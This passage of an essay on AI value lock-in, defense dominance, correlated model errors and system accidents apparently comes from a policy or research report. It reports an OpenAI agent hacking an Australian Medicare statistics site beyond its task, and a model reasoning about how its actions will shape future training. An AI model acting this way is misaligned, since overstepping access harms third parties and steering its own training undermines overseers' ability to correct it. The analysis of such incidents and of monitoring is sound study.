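| Chance of falling per decade | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5% | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.02% | 9.8 | 8.2 | 1.4 |

The middle row is a rough guess at what defenses could do by themselves. If invasions and armed revolts cause three-quarters of all falls, and defenses stop every one of these, the chance of a fall per decade drops from 2 to 0.5 percent. Six of the ten powers would then last a thousand years, but hardly any would last ten thousand, because regimes also collapse when heirs quarrel or officials stop believing in the system. A regime would have to deal with these causes too to reach the bottom row, and an AI that never dies or changes its mind would help it do that.

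Removing one cause of change is not enough if the others are strong. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators seem to lose power in some other way first. Defenses might have a similarly small effect in a country whose government was already close to collapse for economic reasons.

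The calculation also treats the ten powers as independent and the risk as the same in every decade. But one new weapon could endanger all of them at once. Even a small constant risk would eventually bring down nearly all of them, so their power could become permanent only if the risk kept falling.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill describes how a government could make its power permanent. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure their power for another twenty, and those twenty to secure it for forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because a government that keeps extending its secure period faster than time passes may never fall.

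To put numbers on the idea, suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first ten years, 5 percent in the next twenty, 2.5 percent in the next forty, and so on. Its chance of never falling at all is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

Even if the chance of falling stays at 10 percent for each stage, the government has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten stages, which together last more than 10,000 years.

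The government doesn't need a plan for eternal rule at the outset. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could increase stability gradually and decide later what to make permanent. Its first steps could be innocent. If AGI speeds up both invention and politics, people might live through several centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years, and leaders might want more stability just to survive. Once the inspections and central enforcement were in place, making the arrangement last ten times as long might take few additional resources.

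MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He suggests that America's founders may already have passed it. Their liberal values have survived, in altered form, for over two centuries. If the United States leads in AI and builds institutions that enforce those values, the founders will have shaped the very distant future.

This also weakens an otherwise good objection, that every defensive advantage in history has been temporary. Cannon brought down castle walls, and tanks broke through trenches. MacAskill accepts the history, but a regime behind strong defenses needs them to hold only until it has something better. The objection keeps much of its force in the early stages, when a surprise could still bring the regime down. It would lose nearly all of it at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilization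 has made every important invention, because if defense still had the advantage then, no new weapon could take it away.

### Star systems

This kind of lock-in would last longest in space. MacAskill considers a scenario in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. Under finders keepers, the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold nearly everything from then on. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would. People could trade or give away stars later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. He thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up research, because the sun probably gives off enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and every other galaxy within reach.

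The evidence that defenders would win in space is strongest for very long distances. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes an analysis of war between galaxies by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Synchronized lasers could destroy a planet without warning, but their light would take 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and by then any target that moved at random would be somewhere else. An attacker could also send projectiles that steer themselves. Even if they traveled at 90 percent of the speed of light, the light from their launch would arrive more than 250,000 years before they did, and a small push would make them miss. Invasion ships would be even less practical because they have to carry the fuel they need to slow down, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*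 (2026). If braking takes nine tons of fuel for every ton of ship, the attacker has to launch ten tons for each ton that arrives.

Wiblin concludes that each galaxy would probably remain under the control of whoever settled it first. This holds only for civilizations that have spread out and prepared. People living on a single planet would be easy to destroy because its orbit is predictable.

The argument is also weaker between neighboring stars than between galaxies. If two stars are four light-years apart, a projectile traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light arrives only about five months after the light from its launch. Close to Earth, attackers may even have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that new military technology, better mobility and better tracking of objects in orbit now favor them. A defender's advantage could therefore come too late to protect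 the first settlers, who would divide up the stars.

### One ruler or many protected communities

Values and power could become permanent under one world ruler, or in many separate communities that nobody can conquer. Under one ruler, the outcome depends on that person's character. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing views. Strong defenses make it harder to become a world dictator by conquest. But if one country got far enough ahead in AI to dominate the world economically, defenses would help it stay dominant.

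A world of many protected communities spreads the risk, since no single mistake affects everyone. It may also give people more freedom to choose how they live. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land, and thousands of years later almost everyone was a farmer.

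Assadi writes that a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent such a future. Hunter-gatherers with impregnable borders could have gone on hunting. Similarly, a well-defended country could keep human judges and civil servants even if its neighbors replaced theirs with cheaper AI. This is the best argument for strong defenses in the debate about lock-in, because uncontrolled competition can make values permanent too. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that in a stable universe, competition might eventually select the values that spread best. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except work and acquire resources. Defenses that let slower and kinder communities survive would make this outcome less likely.

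But the same defenses would protect a community that enslaved its members or tortured animals. Its neighbors could complain, refuse to trade or offer to take in refugees, but the community could ignore them. A world authority with the power to intervene might itself cause lock-in. How bad a patchwork would be therefore depends on whether people can leave the communities they are born into, and a border that keeps out invaders can also stop residents from leaving.

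Communities that are all fairly decent could still fail to get something they all want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of ten communities gets 30 cents' worth of satisfaction from every dollar anyone spends on ending factory farming, and a full dollar's worth from every dollar it spends on its own comforts. Acting alone, each will spend its money on comforts. Yet if each gave a dollar to end factory farming, each would get $3 worth of satisfaction instead of $1. If the communities had drifted too far apart to agree to this, they would all be permanently worse off than they needed to be.

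### Opinions that converge without force

Protected communities might also become alike without anyone conquering them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. For example, a man tells a chatbot that he thinks a certain vaccine is dangerous. Later versions of the chatbot learn from his messages and those of like-minded people, then suggest to him that the vaccine may be dangerous. He takes this as independent evidence and becomes more confident, although the chatbot is partly repeating his own opinion.

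In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes private measurements, hears the AI's estimate and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much as one's own. If

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group never settles on the truth and becomes ever more confident of a wrong answer. Otherwise everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the failure.

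This condition would be easy to meet when an AI has millions of users if each user's opinion kept the same weight, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. The group then fails only if people trust the AI more than themselves. This is much harder to meet, although many people may well meet it on subjects they know little about.

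Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a hundred copies of a small language model. The copies played people with different opinions on four controversial subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. They repeatedly consulted another copy, presented as an expert, whose only information was the group's opinions. The group ended up near one extreme on every subject. The result is weak evidence of how real people would behave, because the participants were language models imitating people.

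For better evidence, they measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the messages that 167,062 people sent in 837,989 real conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the feedback loop is real, this variety should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. It did so after all three version changes they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

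Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety dropped. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. A modest loss of variety over a year is also far from permanent agreement. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that secure borders alone would keep communities different from one another. If the citizens of ten well-defended countries all asked the same few chatbots for advice, their opinions might converge, and the countries' defenses would not prevent this because the chatbots' replies would not be treated as attacks.

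There are also early signs that AI systems can consider how to preserve their own values. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning in one of its internal models.

### Change without conquest

Well-defended societies can change a great deal without losing a war. In Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains, men rejected votes for women in a national referendum in 1959. Argument led them to accept the change in 1971, very late by European standards. Finnveden and colleagues give two examples of change caused by outside influence. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were so obviously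 richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and frightened its government into rearming. Strong defenses might have made Japan less afraid of the fleet, but they would not have kept Soviet officials from seeing Western wealth.

Trade and growth would also keep changing the balance of power. If two countries start equal and one grows 1 percentage point faster each year, it will be about 145 times as rich as the other after five hundred years. The poorer country would keep its territory but would probably have little say in world affairs. Strong defenses therefore make borders more permanent than influence. Influence might also become stable once technology stopped improving and every star had an owner, but that could take a very long time.

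Hanson doubts that even immortal rulers would keep the same values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it, and old programs gradually stop working. These examples are good evidence against the idea that immortality alone preserves values. They are weaker evidence about an institution that deliberately restores its AI to the original version, since no city can restore its citizens to an earlier state. But Hanson also sees many reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would be separate enough from the rest of its mind to stay fixed while it learned.

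One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, expected that if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another, natural selection would take over and leave the future as unsettled as the course of evolution. That seems right if the institutions can destroy each other. In a defense-dominant world they mostly can't, so selection would have to work through growth, migration and persuasion. A community could avoid all three by admitting no migrants, reading nothing from abroad and producing everything it needed, though it would probably be poor and might lose its members' support.

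### Stability that people might want

Not all lock-in would be bad. Most people would be glad if slavery could never return, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over permanently. A democracy that refuses to protect itself for the long term may allow a worse regime to entrench itself instead. As MacAskill says, it might seem reckless to risk a future fascist takeover, but fascists would use the same argument about democracy.

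Finnveden and colleagues propose a compromise: an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, an AI enforcing a constitution would stop coups and forged ballots but carry out any amendment that citizens had properly passed. This would be much better than a fixed code of laws. However, the first generation would still decide who may vote and what counts as a proper amendment, and the system would depend on the AI never influencing the voters whose decisions it carried out.

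Strong defenses could help with this, because people who don't fear invasion can argue for longer before they decide anything permanent. But they may also feel less need to, since nothing forces a comfortable, well-defended society to examine its values. Switzerland, for example, was in no danger from abroad in 1959, when its male voters rejected women's suffrage.

### Forecasts over very long periods

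Nobody can test a forecast about the next billion years. Karnofsky admits that his treatment of lock-in is thin and that he is "far from confident" in it, but adds that most of his case for the importance of this century survives even if lock-in is impossible. Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lasting institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build them. They give at least a 20 percent probability that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, and are much more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that gave up all progress would face fewer surprises. MacAskill goes further and estimates, as a personal judgment, that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be.

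The case for worrying about lock-in is stronger over centuries than over billions of years, because lock-in for centuries doesn't require interstellar travel or immortal rulers. On the table's assumptions, if armed attacks stopped succeeding and nothing else changed, six in ten powers would last a thousand years. A cruel government that lasted even 500 years would do enormous harm.

Such a government would have little to fear from invaders or rebels, but it would have to trust the AI that kept it in power. Voting among copies of the same AI corrects a random mistake by one copy. If all the copies have the same flaw, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the government's defenses will let them act on it.

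## Accidents caused by systems that are trusted

A government that entrusts its whole security to copies of one AI is an extreme case, but companies have long let software act without human approval. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. Technicians missed the eighth, where the change triggered old code that nobody had used for years. In 45 minutes that server sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

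The exchanges had no reason to refuse the orders, because they came from a member firm over its own connection. A cap on how much the firm could trade in a minute would have helped, since it would have applied to trusted firms as well as attackers. But such a cap has to be loose enough to allow legitimate work, and more varied work requires a looser cap. For example, a cap on the morphine a hospital's AI can prescribe must allow a dose for a dying patient that would kill a healthy one.

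### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it, because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next and there is little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone has understood it.

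Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The valve appeared closed in the control room because the indicator showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was both complex and tightly coupled. A university is also complex, but if two departments book the same lecture hall, they have time to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled, but it behaves predictably.

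Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. The people closest to a system need the freedom to investigate and improvise when it does something unexpected, but they need to carry out drilled orders at once when there is no time for that. He thought no organization could do both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

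### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that should have had frequent disasters by Perrow's reasoning but had very few. They called these high-reliability organizations. Their examples included US Navy aircraft carriers, which land jets about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and explosives. Many of the sailors are barely twenty, and much of the crew changes every year.

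The researchers found that carrier crews managed both things Perrow thought incompatible. They followed the chain of command in routine work, but when the pace picked up, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, watched one another's work and rewarded people who reported their own mistakes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that people who build AI should learn from such organizations.

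This research is good evidence that careful organizations can prevent most accidents for a long time. It is weaker evidence about accidents that must never happen, because carrier crews learned many of their habits from earlier crashes. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident.

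AI could make systems harder to run the way aircraft carriers are run. Agents act faster than people can follow, and an institution that has relied on them for years may have no staff left who can step in. But AI could also rehearse emergencies constantly and stay equally attentive at all hours. Some AI systems could check the work of others, as carrier crews check one another, though this works well only if the systems make different mistakes.

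### Three checkers

Take the tax authority whose AI decides ten million returns a year. Suppose it makes a serious error in 100,000 of them, and three checkers examine every decision. Each checker misses 1 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The authority would then let through about one error every ten years.

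If the checkers are three copies of one model, with the same instructions and documents, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the worst case, all three miss the same nearly 1 percent, or about 1,000 errors a year, and the authority is no better protected than it would be with one checker.

Most real checkers fall somewhere in between. Let *m* be the share of errors that each checker misses, and let *s* be the share of those misses that all the checkers have in common. If the rest are independent, the chance that all three miss an error is roughly

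*ms* + (*m*(1 − *s*))³.

| Share of misses in common | Chance that all three miss an error | Errors let through each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | 500 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

Even a very small overlap removes most of the benefit. If the checkers share just 1 percent of their misses, a hundred times as many errors get through. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, because this reduces only the second term of the formula. With a 10 percent overlap, even a thousand checkers would let through 100 errors a year.

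*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar limit for a large number of AI agents that depend on one underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the US Federal Reserve, compare this to bank lending. A bank that lends to thousands of unrelated businesses can survive a few bankruptcies, but spreading its loans does little good if all the businesses depend on the same supplier. Likewise, in their model, adding more agents cannot reduce the average harm in the worst cases below a certain level. Their numbers are only illustrative, so a regulator can use the result to identify the risk but not to estimate its size.

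### How similar the mistakes of real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random guessing.

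Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, so a customer who compared their answers would have caught almost none of those errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

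These percentages cannot go directly into the table above, because they apply only to cases where two models have both failed and don't measure how often that happens. Some of the agreement may also be harmless. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error. Other questions may have one tempting wrong answer that would fool people as well. Still, nearly every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict, so multiplying their error rates as if they were independent will probably underestimate how often both fail.

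Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent had none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit for the job, and careful human recruiters would have turned them down too. The rest would have had no way of knowing that their 20 rejections were closer to a single decision than to 20 independent ones.

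People's errors overlap as well. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent, because the students had found the same parts of the problem hard.

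Overlapping failure is unusual because it looks so much like success. If three checkers all wrongly approve a decision, nobody objects, and a manager sees a system working as intended. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement about a strange or ambiguous case as a possible warning. It also suggests mixing methods, with some human review and some fixed rules. A rule that no refund may exceed the tax a person has paid is much simpler than a language model, but it blocks an excessive refund however plausible the story behind the claim.

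Checking each agent separately is not enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that agents can pass on mistakes and persuade one another to accept them. They describe a company where one agent handles new employees, another opens computer accounts, and a third runs the payroll. If the first agent registers a person who was never hired, the other two may give that person a login and a salary while doing their own jobs correctly. Reid and colleagues advise testing the whole group in stages, starting with simulations, so that early failures do little damage.

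A shared model is easier to fix because one repair works for every copy, while ten different models have ten sets of flaws to find. For small, frequent errors that people notice and correct, a single well-tested model may be the better choice. Using different models matters most when one failure everywhere at once would be much worse than many failures at different times.

### A false alarm between two countries

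Systems built by rivals can also fail together if each one reacts to the other. Critch illustrates this with a short story called Flash War. Countries A and B each develop AI that monitors foreign weapons. To deter an attack, each country sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects one. Country A's system then malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

In a second version, people watch the alarms and make the decision, but their governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Country A's system malfunctions, the people obey their orders, and the result is the same.

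Critch accepts that one could call this an accident, and that more reliable alarms would make it less likely. But he thinks the threats are as much a cause as the malfunction, because without them a false alarm would only be embarrassing. Better alarms also only delay an accidental war. If each of the two systems has a one in a thousand chance per year of starting a war by mistake, the chance of such a war within fifty years is nearly 10 percent.

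On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve hundreds and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on clouds rather than rocket flames. An officer ordered to trust the alarm would have provided no protection against this error, but Petrov had his own reason to doubt the system and was willing to act on it.

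Protection against intruders can set off such a chain. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, according to Sagan, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and sounded the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, this set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his headlights to stop them.

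Flash War does not fit well in a world where defenses stop nearly all attacks. It begins with a fault in a trusted system, but the retaliation is an attack on Country B, and most of Country B would survive if defenses worked that well. The story is therefore mainly a warning about weapons that defenses cannot yet stop, most obviously nuclear missiles.

Automatic defenses could still produce a milder version without any weapons. Suppose ten banks each have a security system that cuts off any other bank that appears compromised. One system mistakes a rush of holiday payments for theft and cuts off the bank that sent them. That bank's payments pile up and go out in irregular bursts by other routes, which the remaining systems flag as a sign of an intruder. An hour later, all the banks have cut each other off, as their systems were designed to do, and nobody in the country can pay for groceries.

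### When the protection is what fails

Security software often needs more access to a computer than almost any other program, because it has to watch for attacks. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that runs in the core of Windows. On July 19, 2024, it released an update that made the program look for a twenty-first value in a list of twenty, an error that made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but crashed computers could not easily download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

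The victims were organizations that had paid for good protection. CrowdStrike's faulty update went out to all customers at once because it was meant to help them recognize new threats quickly. The company has since released such updates in stages. If a first stage had reached 1% of the computers that crashed, 85,000 would have failed, and CrowdStrike would have had a chance to stop the update before it reached the other 8.4 million.

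Delaying a patch to test it also carries risk, because the computer stays open to attack in the meantime. Suppose an untested patch has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious outage, each day of testing halves that chance, and a successful attack would be as bad as an outage. How long to test the patch then depends on how quickly attackers are likely to use the flaw it fixes.

| Chance of a successful attack per day of delay | Best length of testing | Total risk of an attack or outage |
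|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 days | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2 days | 3.3% |
| 4% | None | 5.0% |

In the last row, it makes sense to install the patch at once, and the only remaining risk is an accident. Better attackers therefore cause harm even when all their attacks fail, because they leave defenders no time to test patches. In a defense-dominant world, if other layers of protection keep the daily chance of an attack low, defenders can take time to test, and outages become rarer too.

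Releasing a patch in stages helps less with security flaws than with ordinary ones. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google has reported that criminals use language models to work backward from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Once the first customers get a patch, attackers may be able to use it to find the flaw and attack customers who are still waiting.

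### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November 2026, several large American organizations had serious computer failures within a week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and office software worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
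| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | Its app store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

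The NSA's outage is the best example of hardening gone wrong, though the evidence has gaps. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organizations were hurrying to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and that some of the NSA's systems had not come back up afterward. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed this but did not know whether AI or a person had found the flaw. Matishak's earlier article, *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (2026), cites another source who said the network had been unstable for weeks, so the patch may have been the last of several problems.

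*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found, though JPMorgan Chase itself mentioned only a bug. Large computer systems failed in clusters long before AI, so the whole week should not be attributed to it. But Senator Mark Warner told ABC News that AI finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that organizations have to patch everything at once, on equipment never designed for that pace. Such pressure is plausible whatever caused these particular outages. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

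The NSA also coped fairly well. Toropin and Tucker (2026) reported in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the agency said its critical work continued and its systems had several layers of redundancy. Backup centers elsewhere in the country could take over. The agency asked employees to arrive at different times, because tens of thousands of people logging in together put the most strain on the network. In Perrow's terms, staggering arrivals made a tightly coupled system looser.

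### The Medicare portal

Some accidents are harder to separate from attacks. Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending for an internal task. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

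The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public search page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's programs and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The company discovered the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs, and notified Services Australia, the agency in charge of the website, on September 10. Its email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident a week after that.

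OpenAI had given an agent computing power, internet access and a harmless assignment, and the agent did something nobody at the company had asked for. This was an accident for OpenAI and an intrusion for Services Australia. Whether it was also an attack depends on whether an AI agent can act deliberately. Either way, the agent's commands would have failed if Services Australia had repaired the flaw before June.

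The case therefore partly supports hardening. When a system trusted by one organization crosses into another organization's property, the second organization's defenses can contain the accident. OpenAI's agents crossed the same kind of boundary at Hugging Face. Australia would not have had this protection if Services Australia itself had deployed the agent, given it access to the records for a study of medical spending, and then found that it had altered them.

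The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reaches a similar view. It calls basic cyber defenses essential and recommends fewer old systems and fewer systems open to the internet. It also finds that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but did not suit an incident without an attacker, which is one reason the news spread so slowly. In 2024, national auditors had already judged Services Australia poorly prepared to keep working or recover after a serious breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

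White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI apologized to Australian parliamentarians in October and described new internal safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable incidents in other countries, and PM&C expects more. The disclosures show that such accidents are not isolated, but they are a poor guide to how common the accidents are, because the companies can report only what they have looked for and found.

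### Defenses that also work against accidents

The part of hardening that is most useful against a trusted system is the part that works whatever the cause of the harm.

Isolating systems from one another limits how far a failure spreads. Suppose each system that fails brings down 0.9 others on average. A single fault then takes down about ten systems in total, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If better barriers between the systems cut the average to 0.5, a fault takes down only two. At an average of 1 or more, a failure can spread through the whole network. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold for groups of AI agents and show that it depends on how people connect the agents. They add that barriers between computers may not be enough if one faulty agent can persuade the others to copy it. Isolation also doesn't help when every system installs the same bad update, because the failure starts in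 all of them.

Backups let an organization undo a system's changes to its data, provided the system cannot reach them. An AI that manages a company's files may well have permission to delete old copies, so at least one copy has to be kept where the AI cannot delete it. The company also has to notice the problem in time. If an agent has been entering wrong drug allergies into patient records for six months without anyone noticing, last night's backup contains those errors too.

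Staged rollout applies to new AI models as much as to patches. A hospital group could try a new model in one clinic for a month before using it in fifty, though rivals who skip the trial will seem to be ahead. The trial catches faults that show up quickly and in ordinary conditions. It would miss a fault that appears only in an unusual situation, such as an epidemic, and that fault would then affect all fifty clinics at once.

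Recovery depends most on preparation. NCSC's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, official guidance from New Zealand, tells organizations to review their business continuity and disaster recovery plans, and to replace or isolate old systems where they can. It recommends automatic patching only where a failure would do little harm, which is sensible given the NSA's experience. A plan is of little use if nobody has practiced it. Even the airlines that recovered fastest from the CrowdStrike failure needed people to repair crashed computers in person.

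### How far these incidents are from a catastrophe

None of these accidents came close to a catastrophe. Knight Capital lost its own money, the planes stayed on the ground, and the Medicare agent left a small file. People could repair the damage and do without the system in the meantime.

As a rough test, a failure is dangerous if the repair takes longer than people can wait. A city with five days' worth of food in its shops and warehouses will have few problems if its automated delivery network fails for a day. If the network fails for three weeks, people will go hungry, even though the fault may be just as small. Repairs can also depend on one another. For example, engineers might need a working phone network to restart the power stations that supply the phone network.

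Repairs would take much longer if the same fault were everywhere. The CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, so technicians could look up the fix on a machine that still worked, and customers could switch to another airline. If nearly all hospitals, power companies and food suppliers used agents based on one model, and an update made all the agents fail at once, there might be no unaffected organization to help. Nobody knows how likely this is. Companies now use several models from different developers, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that these models are less varied than their brand names imply.

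The other way to fail the test is to do something that no repair can undo, such as releasing a poisonous gas or launching a missile. Nagaraj and Lee break down the expected harm from an agent into the probability, severity and reach of a harmful action. They prove that only prevention, and not monitoring or undoing, can control irreversible harm. The proof assumes that no reviewer can step in before the action takes effect, but where a delay is possible, a company can give a reviewer time by making the agent wait an hour for a person's approval. If the action can't be delayed, the safest course is to make the harmful action physically impossible. For example, a water company could let AI run its treatment plant but install a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose of chlorine, so that nobody would be poisoned even if the AI was wrong or had been hacked.

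A company can buy its own pump, but it can't create variety across an industry by itself. Suppose the best medical model misses 1 percent of dangerous drug combinations and the second-best misses 1.2 percent. Every hospital in a region has good reason to choose the best one, but then a single bad update could close them all on the same night. A hospital that chose the second-best model would be slightly less safe on ordinary days, and most of the benefit would go to patients of neighboring hospitals, who would have somewhere to go when their own hospitals failed.

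## The case that someone must still coordinate

A regional health authority could solve the hospitals' problem by telling half of them to buy the second-best model. It could also pay those hospitals a little extra, since their patients would get slightly worse drug checks.

The health authority is a small coordinating actor, a body that can make many parties keep to a common limit. The four risks that remain in a defended world may require larger coordinating actors, though what those actors would need to do differs for each risk.

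### Four tasks

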